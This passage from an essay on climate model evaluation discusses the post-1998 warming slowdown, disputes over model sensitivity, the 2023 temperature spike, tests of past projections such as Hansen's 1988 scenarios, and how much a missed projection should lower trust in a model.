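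The runs that used observed Pacific temperatures reproduced the slowdown. With the long-term trend removed, their average correlated with observed global temperature at 0.70 over 1970–2012, compared with 0.26 for the runs in which the Pacific evolved freely. In another ten runs, with forcing fixed at its 1990 level, the cooler Pacific of the 2000s made global temperature about 0.15 °C lower than in the 1990s.

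This is strong evidence that the Pacific caused much of the slowdown, but it is an explanation after the event. Kosaka and Xie gave their model the observed Pacific temperatures, which a forecaster would have had to predict, and they write that such episodes are hard to predict several years ahead. They also could not rule out that forcing had caused some of the Pacific cooling. They thought internal variability was more likely because all the models projected a warmer tropical Pacific as greenhouse gases increased. If the models were wrong about that, imposing the observed temperatures would have hidden that error.

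In the same runs, the Pacific also sped up warming between the 1970s and the late 1990s. If La Niña explains the slow warming after 1998, El Niño should also explain some of the fast warming before then.

Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *Well-estimated global surface warming in climate projections selected for ENSO phase*, used runs from 18 CMIP5 models without imposing any temperatures on them. For each fifteen-year period since 1950, they kept the runs in which the Niño 3.4 region of the tropical Pacific happened to warm or cool at nearly the observed rate. These runs mostly matched the observed global temperature trends, including the slow warming of 1998–2012, while the runs with the least similar Pacific trends often did not.

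However, the maps for 1998–2012 combine only the four best and four worst matches, which is a small sample. As with analogue forecasts, the selection may also have favoured models that warm slowly for other reasons. Risbey and colleagues acknowledge that the models have errors in their forcing and El Niños, and that their method leaves out other sources of variability. The method also can't serve as a forecast, because nobody in 1998 knew how the Pacific would change over the next fifteen years.

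### Could anyone have predicted the slowdown?

Meehl, Teng and Arblaster (2014), in *Climate model simulations of the observed early-2000s hiatus of global warming*, counted how often free-running simulations had produced the slowdown by chance. In 10 of 262 runs, about 4%, the trend for 2000–2013 was as low as the observed one, under 0.04 °C per decade. On average, those ten runs had a cool tropical Pacific, as the real world did.

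They then considered what the initialised models of the 2010s would have predicted in the 1990s. They used hindcasts from 16 models, averaged over years 3 to 7 after each start date. For start dates from 1960 to 1987, the hindcasts of global temperature were closer to observations than a "no change" forecast in 18 of 28 cases. That is not statistically significant by the sign test, which would require 20 even if the overlapping periods were independent. Hindcasts that began in the late 1990s captured the slowdown. The one from 1996 predicted the cool Pacific of 1998–2002 well, with a correlation of 0.75 between the predicted and observed temperature patterns over the Pacific and Atlantic.

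A forecaster in 1996 might still have ignored that prediction, because the hindcasts started in 1986 to 1991 had lost their skill, and most of the periods they covered would have been over by then. Meehl and colleagues suspect that the models handled Pinatubo badly or received faulty data about it. They present the exercise as hypothetical and warn that false alarms would undermine trust in a real forecasting system.

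The published forecasts, Smith's in 2007 and Keenlyside's in 2008, were less successful. In 2013, Kosaka and Xie wrote that the slowdown was probably temporary and that warming would resume when the Pacific returned to a warm state. Warming did resume, although anyone relying on the long-term trend would have expected the same.

### Were the models too sensitive?

Marotzke and Forster (2015), in *Forcing, feedback and internal variability in global temperature trends*, compared 114 model runs with observations for every fifteen-year period between 1900 and 2012. The observed trend for the period starting in 1998 was below all 114 simulated trends, and the observed trend for the period starting in 1927 was above 110 of them. Averaged over all periods, the observed trend was 0.088 °C per decade and the simulated trend was 0.086 °C. They concluded that the models had no general bias. But an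 average over all periods can hide an error that matters only in recent decades, when greenhouse forcing has been strongest.

To find out why the runs differed, Marotzke and Forster used a simple energy balance:

temperature trend = forcing trend / (α + κ) + internal variability

The study used a statistical regression on 75 runs from 18 models to estimate how much internal variability, forcing, α and κ each contributed to differences in warming trends. α is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, so a sensitive model has a low α, and κ describes how readily heat passes into the deeper ocean. Over fifteen years, internal variability produced a range of 0.26 °C per decade, against 0.11 for all the other terms together. Over 62 years, differences in forcing mattered most, and α and κ each contributed only about 0.01 °C per decade. The study therefore found no apparent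 basis for the claim that models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases.

The independent researcher Nic Lewis called the method circular. As Lewis (2015), in *Marotzke and Forster’s circular attribution of CMIP5 intermodel warming differences*, explains, nobody had recorded the forcing in these runs directly. Forster and other colleagues had estimated it from the runs' own temperatures:

F = N + αT

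where N is the net flow of heat into the planet and T is the warming so far. Marotzke and Forster were then using F to explain T, although T had gone into the calculation of F. Lewis also objected that they had treated 75 runs as independent when there were only 18 models.

In a reply on the blog Climate Lab Book, Marotzke and Forster, in *Marotzke & Forster response*, say the calculation removes the influence of temperature instead of adding it. As a planet warms, it loses more heat, which reduces N, and adding αT reverses that reduction. The argument is sound if α is correct. If it isn't, the estimated forcing has an error that grows with the warming:

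error in F = (α used − true α) × T

If a run has warmed by 0.8 °C and the α used is 0.3 watts per square metre per degree too high, the estimated forcing is 0.24 watts per square metre too high. A difference caused by the model's response could then appear in the regression as an effect of forcing. Marotzke and Forster concede some ambiguity between forcing and feedback, and say α and κ change over the historical period.

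The dispute matters much more for the 62-year trends than for the slowdown. Lewis agrees that internal variability probably explains most fifteen-year gaps between models and observations, though perhaps not the latest one. The claim that the models' sensitivity had no detectable effect on longer trends is much less secure, and the conclusion that the models do not overreact to greenhouse gases relied on it.

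Lewis has a broader case that many models are too sensitive. Sensitive models tend to have stronger aerosol cooling, so they could match the warming of the whole twentieth century about as well as other models. According to Lewis, aerosols then changed little for some 35 years, and the sensitive models warmed much faster than the real world. Lewis also estimates sensitivity from observations, with a formula of this kind:

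sensitivity = forcing from doubled CO₂ × observed warming / (change in forcing − change in heat uptake)

In 2015 Lewis and Curry used this method to get a best estimate of about 1.6 °C, while the IPCC's 2021 assessment gave 3 °C. The formula needs good estimates of aerosol forcing and assumes that every watt of forcing has the same effect. Marvel and colleagues used a NASA model to argue that this assumption fails, which would raise the estimates. Lewis (2016) disputed their calculations, and Marvel's co-author Gavin Schmidt defended them in a blog post, *Marvel et al (2015) Part III* (2016). The formula also leaves out any greenhouse warming that a cool Pacific has temporarily suppressed. Kosaka and Xie likewise warned that estimates of sensitivity depend on where the tropical oceans warm.

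### The jump of 2023

In December 2022 the Met Office forecast that 2023 would be 1.20 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, with a range of 1.08 to 1.32 °C. According to the WMO, it was 1.45 °C warmer. The Met Office correctly predicted that 2023 would be warmer than 2022, and its forecast was slightly more accurate than assuming no change from 2022, which would have given 1.15 °C. But 2023 was 0.25 °C warmer than the central estimate, about twice the 0.12 °C between that estimate and the top of the range.

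El Niño is the obvious explanation for the 2023 warming spike, since one developed in the middle of that year after three years of La Niña. But El Niño's effect on global temperature is usually delayed, and every month from June 2023 onwards was the warmest such month on record. Raghuraman, Soden and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 global warming spike was driven by the El Niño–Southern Oscillation*, examined model runs with internal variability alone. A rise as large as that from 2022 to 2023 occurred in only 1.6% of years, but in about 10% of cases when an El Niño directly followed a long La Niña. In the illustrative series, which has no El Niño, the figure for a rise of 0.30 °C is 2.4%.

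Cleaner air may also have contributed to the warmth of 2023. In January 2020 an international rule cut the permitted sulphur content of ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, which left fewer aerosols to brighten clouds. Most estimates of the resulting warming by 2023 are below 0.1 °C, though Hansen and colleagues argue for a much larger effect. CMIP6 simulations use recorded aerosol emissions only up to 2014 and scenarios after that, so some of their forcing for 2023 may be wrong.

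Satellites also recorded unusually little reflected sunlight. Goessling, Rackow and Jung (2024), in *Recent global temperature surge intensified by record-low planetary albedo*, found that known causes left about 0.2 °C of the 2023 temperature unexplained, and attributed most of that gap to a decline in low cloud. That decline could be due to forcing, if less aerosol caused it, or to internal variability, if it was a chance fluctuation. It could also be a response to warming. If models understate that response, future warming will be greater than projected.

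From April 2023 to March 2024, average sea surface temperature beat the previous record by 0.25 °C. Terhaar, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected*, estimate that a jump of that size happens about once in 500 years at the current rate of warming, with a range of roughly 200 to 1,200 years. Some of their 270 model runs contained similar jumps, after which temperatures returned to the long-term trend. The models can therefore produce such an event without any new physics, but its rarity is still a good reason to look for other causes.

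Later temperatures suggest that the excess was not all temporary. If it had been, 2025 should have been about 1.25 °C, the forecast for 2023 plus two years of warming at the recent rate. It was 1.44 °C, despite a weak La Niña. Either the Met Office's methods allowed for too little warming in the underlying temperature, or its estimate of that temperature was already too low in 2022. The average of the free-running simulations, by contrast, was almost exactly right for 2025.

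## When does a miss count against a thirty-year projection?

Climate scientists have attributed the 2008 dip in global temperature to La Niña, and much of the slowdown in warming after 1998 to the tropical Pacific. They had evidence both times, but critics can fairly say that the explanation is convenient. If modellers can attribute any gap between a projection and the observations to internal variability, no observation could refute a model, and agreement with observations would mean little.

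This objection fails because internal variability is limited in size, and the longer the period, the less it matters compared with the warming.

### How much internal variability can excuse

The illustrative series warms by 0.2 °C per decade. The table shows the range that contains 95% of its trends if the noise has a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next. The last column repeats the calculation with noise that is 50% larger.

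| Length of period | Range of trends, °C per decade | Range with 50% more noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −0.10 to 0.50 | −0.25 to 0.65 |
| 15 years | 0.03 to 0.37 | −0.06 to 0.46 |
| 20 years | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.38 |
| 30 years | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

If the projection is 0.2 °C per decade, internal variability can explain ten years of slight cooling, but not thirty years without warming. The noise would have to be three times as large as in the series to explain that. Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers found a gap of 0.16 °C per decade between simulated and observed warming for 1993–2012. This noise can explain only 0.12 °C per decade over twenty years, so critics were right to ask for a further explanation.

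The test is not very sensitive, though. Even after thirty years, a model that warms 30% too fast would still pass, and after fifty years, so would one that warms about 16% too fast.

For a real model, researchers get these limits from a large ensemble of runs with the same forcing. They calculate the trend over the same period in each run and see where the observed trend falls among them. If the model has the right forcing, response and variability, the real world is like one more run, and the chance that its trend lies outside the range of all N simulated trends is 2/(N + 1). That is 18% for ten runs and 2% for a hundred. An ensemble of different models provides a weaker test because its range also includes differences between the models' forced responses.

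The same method can also show that a mismatch is not evidence against a model. *The Impact of Natural External Forcing on Ocean Heat Uptake Efficiency* (2025) reports observations of the ocean taking up heat more efficiently in the western Pacific and Indian Ocean and less efficiently in the eastern Pacific. The average of the models doesn't show this pattern, but some runs of one American model do and others show the reverse, so the mismatch with the average doesn't count against that model.

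### What if the simulated variability is wrong?

These limits come from the model under test, which is a weakness. If the model's internal variability is too weak, the range is too narrow and the model may fail even if its forced response is right, while too much variability may let a bad model pass.

Hébert and Laepple (2025), in *Lacking oceanic-driven internal multidecadal climate variability is compensated by forced variability*, argue that many models produce too little variability from the oceans. They removed the part of each place's temperature that follows carbon dioxide forcing, then compared the remaining swings over 30 to 80 years in observations and in 270 runs of nine models. In the middle latitudes, the observed swings were larger over the oceans than deep inside the continents, but the modeled swings were usually larger over land, especially in models that respond strongly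 to aerosols and volcanic eruptions.

Hébert and Laepple conclude that the real swings came mostly from the ocean, and that too much forced variability in models may be making up for weak ocean variability. If so, a model could match the size of past swings for the wrong reason. The evidence is thin because the middle latitudes contain only six independent regions of the size they used.

According to Hébert and Laepple, models seem to reproduce the overall variability of global temperature, but not that of individual regions. Most of the simulated global variability comes from forcing, so the models' internal variability might still be too weak. But the last column of the table shows that even 50% more noise could not explain thirty years without warming.

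Researchers can also check whether internal variability explains a miss. If a cool Pacific held global temperature down, measurements in the Pacific must show it. The ocean as a whole should also have kept gaining heat, as it did in all hundred runs of the German model described earlier. If the ocean stopped gaining heat for several years while greenhouse gases rose and no volcano erupted, internal variability would be a much less plausible explanation.

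### Seventeen old projections

Some projections are now old enough to test directly. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming observed from each one's publication to 2017, or to the year the projection ended.

As published, ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations: the 95% interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little. The average skill score of the 17 was 0.69, measured against a forecast of "no change". That forecast is easy to beat in a warming world, but scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades, and a trend line fitted to those decades would have projected more cooling.

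A model with perfect physics still projects the wrong temperature if its scenario has the wrong emissions. In eight of the 17 projections, forcing rose clearly faster or more slowly than in later estimates of what really happened. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = 3.7 × warming / increase in human-caused forcing

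Here 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

### Hansen's projections of 1988

James Hansen's group published three scenarios in 1988. Scenario A had high emissions, scenario C had drastic cuts, and the group called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible".

| Scenario | Growth in forcing compared with reality | Skill as published | Skill after correction for forcing | Consistent after correction? |
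|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 | Yes |
| B | 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 | Yes |
| C | Almost no growth after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 | No |

Scenario B overestimated the warming after publication by about 54%. Much of the excess arose because concentrations of methane and halocarbons (industrial gases such as those once used in refrigerators) rose less than Hansen's group had assumed. The scenario's total forcing was about 27% too high, and dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model still warmed roughly 21% too much for its forcing. Part of that 21% arises because the model's figures are for air temperature everywhere, whereas the observations use water temperature over the oceans, which lowers the observed trend by about 7%. Allowing for this leaves an excess of around 13%.

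That remainder is within the margin of error, but it may still be real. The model's climate sensitivity was about 4.2 °C, compared with the IPCC's current best estimate of 3 °C. "Consistent with observations" therefore does not mean the model had the right sensitivity.

The correction fails for scenario C. Forcing in that scenario levelled off after 2000, but the simulated ocean was still warming in response to earlier forcing, so temperature kept rising. Dividing that warming by a small increase in forcing makes the model look far too responsive. The same model passes in scenarios A and B, so the failure in C must come from the formula.

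### Is it fair to correct a projection afterwards?

A critic may see this correction as another excuse, found once the result was known. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. made a moderate version of this complaint in a 2008 comment, which he reposted under *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (Schmidt, 2019), an article by a co-author of the study. Pielke wanted to judge Hansen's forecast by the scenario closest to what had happened, and on this basis he found it too warm. He did not blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions.

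This approach needs no correction formula, but it works only if one of the scenarios is close to reality, and none of Hansen's was. The 54% error mattered to anyone who had planned for the warming in scenario B. But most of it would not carry over to a new projection with different emissions, whereas an error in the model's response would.

J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the observed temperature only because too strong a response made up for too little forcing, and it failed once Hausfather and colleagues corrected for the forcing. Five other projections went from failing to passing, partly because the margins of error widened to reflect uncertainty about the actual forcing. The average skill stayed at 0.69, so the rise from 10 to 14 passing projections overstates how much the correction improved the match.

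Analysts may choose whichever forcing estimate makes their model look most accurate, and aerosol forcing is uncertain enough to give them a wide range to choose from. Schmidt also acknowledges that the right way to make the correction is not obvious, since a watt of one forcing may warm the surface more than a watt of another.

Rerunning the old models with the greenhouse gases, aerosols and solar changes that actually occurred, and altering nothing else, would be better. A rerun would include the ocean's delay and avoid the problem with scenario C. It would not settle how strong the real aerosol forcing was, so each model would need several runs covering the plausible range. Modelling groups could prepare now by archiving their code and stating which forcing data they will accept.

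Even then, the 17 projections are not independent tests, because Hansen's group supplied five of them and all are compared with the same observed record. Many came from simple energy-balance models that did not simulate weather or ocean currents. Their success is good evidence that global temperature follows forcing at roughly the calculated rate, but weak evidence that today's far more complex models get regional changes right.

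### A forecast from the 1990s

In 1999, scientists at the Met Office and the University of Oxford forecast that the decade ending in December 2012 would be about 0.25 °C warmer than the decade ending in August 1996. Allen, Mitchell and Stott (2013) checked this forecast in *Test of a decadal climate forecast*. It was correct to within a few hundredths of a degree, according to Carbon Brief's *What does it mean when a climate model gets it right?* (2013). The researchers considered 16 years about the minimum for such a test.

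The climate scientist James Annan liked the exercise but thought the group had been very lucky. As *Decadal prediction stuff part 2* (2013) explains, the forecast's range was so wide that the temperature could hardly have fallen outside it. From the published graph, Annan estimated the observed warming at 0.27 °C and the average of the newer CMIP5 models at about 0.41 °C. The outcome fell within both forecasts' ranges, so he did not accept this one result as proof that either method was better.

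The forecasters had also adjusted their model to fit temperatures from 1946 to 1996, which cut its response to greenhouse gases by about a fifth. Because the forecast's success reflects both the model and this adjustment, it supports correcting a model's forced response with past observations, but it is weaker evidence for the unadjusted model.

### Longer periods and larger areas

Hindcasts allow more comparisons, although modellers already knew the outcomes. *The hindcast skill of the CMIP ensembles* (Sakaguchi, Zeng and Brunke, 2012) tested how well free-running simulations reproduced temperature trends over different periods and areas. According to *Global climate prediction system models tested* (Stolte, 2012), the study used seven models and looked at trends of 10 to 50 years starting in 1900, 1901 and so on.

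The models showed limited skill for trends of 10 to about 30 years in areas up to 20 degrees across. Their skill improved rapidly at around 30 years, and also as the area grew from 30 degrees across to whole bands of latitude. The thresholds depended on the measure of skill. Zeng thought both climate scientists and sceptical weather forecasters had a point, because the models showed skill for continents over three decades but could not predict the next 10 or 20 years in a particular area.

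The ensemble's spread did not always become more realistic over longer periods or larger areas. A model can therefore simulate the average trend well but give a poor estimate of how large a miss internal variability can explain.

### Twenty-two models that fail a long-run test

A much harsher verdict comes from Beenstock and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the historic tracking of climate models*, who examined monthly hindcasts of global temperature from 22 models for 1880–2010. All the hindcasts correlated strongly with observations, as almost any rising series would. They therefore applied a cointegration test, a method from economics for series that wander instead of returning to a fixed average. Two such series are cointegrated if some combination of them stays stable:

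tracking error = observed temperature − constant − b × simulated temperature

The two series move together in the long run if the tracking error keeps returning to its average. Otherwise, their correlation may be spurious. All 22 models failed this test, so Beenstock and colleagues concluded that none of them tracks global temperature in the long run.

That result is serious for anyone who relies on correlation, but it does not show that the models respond wrongly to greenhouse gases. A model with the right response would also fail if its aerosol forcing were wrong by an amount that drifted over the decades. Slow internal variability is another difficulty, because over 131 years a swing that takes 60 years to reverse can look like permanent wandering.

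The test also doesn't measure how large the error is. A model can fail whether its tracking error wanders by a tenth of a degree or a whole degree. And if the analyst estimates *b* from the data, as is usual, a model that warms twice as fast as the real world can pass with *b* = 0.5. For someone who wants to know the warming by 2056, that doubled rate would be a far worse fault than a small wandering error.

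*Estimating Earth's Temperature Response with Transformed and Augmented OLS* (2026) applies the same idea to forcing and observed temperature, which it treats as cointegrated. If they are, errors in the forcing supplied to the models are an obvious possible explanation for Beenstock's result. Repeating his test with several plausible histories of aerosol forcing would show how much those errors matter.

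### Regional trends that models rarely reproduce

The clearest current mismatches between models and observations are regional. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well models reproduce observed trends. They list global temperature, atmospheric water vapour and the weakening of the northern summer jet stream among the successes. They also list partial successes, where models get the direction of a trend right but its size wrong. For instance, the imbalance between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it loses has grown faster since 2001 than models simulate.

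One of the outright failures is in the tropical Pacific, where the temperature difference between the warm west and the cooler east has increased, while most model runs show a decrease. A newer model has the same trouble. Only a few of its ten runs show the cooling observed in the southeastern tropical Pacific, according to *Remote Influences of Land Surface Temperature* (2026).

This matters for global projections because a cool eastern Pacific can hold down global temperature for years, as it did during the slowdown. Simpson and colleagues note that models tend to match the global rise while warming the tropical Pacific too much, so some of their success may come from errors that cancel. If the observed pattern is a chance fluctuation, it will eventually reverse and add to global warming. If it is part of the forced response, it may last, and projections with the opposite pattern will be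 wrong about rainfall and storms in many places.

Models have also failed to reproduce the change in winter winds over the North Atlantic. Blackport and Fyfe, in *Climate models fail to capture strengthening wintertime North Atlantic jet*, found that the jet stream there strengthened more from 1951 to 2020 than in any of 303 runs from 44 models. If the real world were one more run, the chance of its showing the largest increase would be 1 in 304. This figure is rough, because the runs come from different models and scientists pay most attention to the worst mismatches. Among 300 independent regional trends, about one would be this extreme by luck. But this trend covers seventy years and affects rain in Europe, so luck is not a satisfying explanation.

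### Wrong response or unusual variability?

Simpson and colleagues list five places where the fault could lie when a model disagrees with observations: the model's response to forcing, its internal variability, the forcing supplied to it, the observations and the method of comparison. The first two are hard to tell apart because there is only one real-world climate history to compare with the model.

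*Forced Component Estimation Statistical Method Intercomparison Project (ForceSMIP)* (Wills, Deser and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test of 30 statistical and machine learning methods, including a few simple reference methods. Contributors developed their methods on large ensembles from five models. They then received ten unlabelled climate histories for 1950–2022, nine from single model runs and one from observations, and estimated the forced response in each. For the simulated histories, the correct answer was the average of the large ensemble.

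Many methods did well on the simulated histories, but methods with similar skill there gave widely different estimates of the forced response in the real world. In the North Atlantic, for example, it is still hard to say how much of the past change is forced. Skill on simulated data is not enough to choose between these estimates, because the real climate may differ from all the models.

A method that relies on the observed record alone has a related problem. Mankovich, Gavrilov and Camps-Valls (2026), in *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations*, fit this equation to a single climate history:

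next state = A × present state + B × forcing + noise

The forced response is the accumulated effect of past forcing, which fades at a rate set by *A*. The method counts the rest as internal variability. When Mankovich and colleagues tested it on model runs, it did as well as or better than standard methods. But the remainder also includes any response to forcing that is missing or wrong in the input data. If the aerosol data are wrong, for example, the method can label a forced change "internal".

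More years of data will help, since a chance fluctuation should fade or reverse while a forced trend continues. For the Pacific and the North Atlantic, people may have to make decisions before that happens. Until then, it would be unwise to assume that the models are right and that chance explains the misses.

### Adequate for what?

Given these failures, a model should be judged purpose by purpose rather than accepted or rejected as a whole. The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that, because every climate model is known to be false in some respects, agreement with observations can at most confirm that a model is adequate for a stated purpose. A model that gets the North Atlantic jet wrong may be inadequate for planning flood defences in Britain but still adequate for estimating global warming to within a third.

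Parker's principle makes evaluation harder because evaluators have to explain why an observation is relevant to a particular purpose. The jet is only slightly connected with global average temperature, but the Pacific pattern is strongly connected with it, so a miss there counts against both uses. Modellers can also abuse the principle by narrowing the purpose after every miss, which makes the model unfalsifiable again. They therefore have to state the purpose before comparing the model with observations.

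Another philosopher, Joel Katzav, doubted in 2014 that scientists can usually confirm even this much. He thought assessments of climate models should normally aim to show that a future climate is a real possibility, and perhaps how remote it is, rather than establish what will happen. He therefore considered the IPCC's focus on confidence in model predictions misguided.

Katzav's caution suits regional rainfall and winds, where models disagree with the observations for unknown reasons, but it seems too strong for global temperature. Scientists published most of the old projections decades before the outcome, so they could not have tuned the projections to match it, and most gave roughly the right warming for the forcing used. That supports treating such projections as more than bare possibilities, at least while the climate stays fairly close to conditions already observed.

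### Which misses should lower trust

A fair test requires specifying the quantity, period, forcing data and allowed range before the outcome is known. In every row of the table except the last, the model's purpose is to project global temperature thirty years ahead.

| Kind of run | Miss | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Free-running simulations | The average misses a warm or cool year, or a trend of under about 15 years | Almost none, unless a large known forcing, such as an eruption, should have dominated |
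| Large ensemble of free-running simulations | The observed trend over 15 to 20 years is outside nearly all runs | Some loss, until evidence from the Pacific, the ocean's heat content or the forcing explains the gap |
| Large ensemble rerun with actual forcing | The observed trend over 30 years or more is outside the range, even with 50% more variability | A large loss |
| Initialised predictions | One forecast fails | Almost none |
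| Initialised predictions | Forecasts from many start dates warm too fast or too slowly before drift correction | Some loss, and a large one if the model's free-running simulations have the same error over decades |
| Several large ensembles | A regional trend over 30 years or more is outside all runs | A large loss for that region, but for global temperature only if there is a physical link |

Suppose a model projects a steady 0.2 °C per decade from 2026, and forcing follows the assumed scenario. With noise like that in the illustrative series, a cooler 2028 would not count against the projection. A flat trend from 2026 to 2041 would be a warning. A trend below 0.10 or above 0.30 °C per decade from 2026 to 2056 would mean the projection had failed, even if internal variability were 50% larger than expected.
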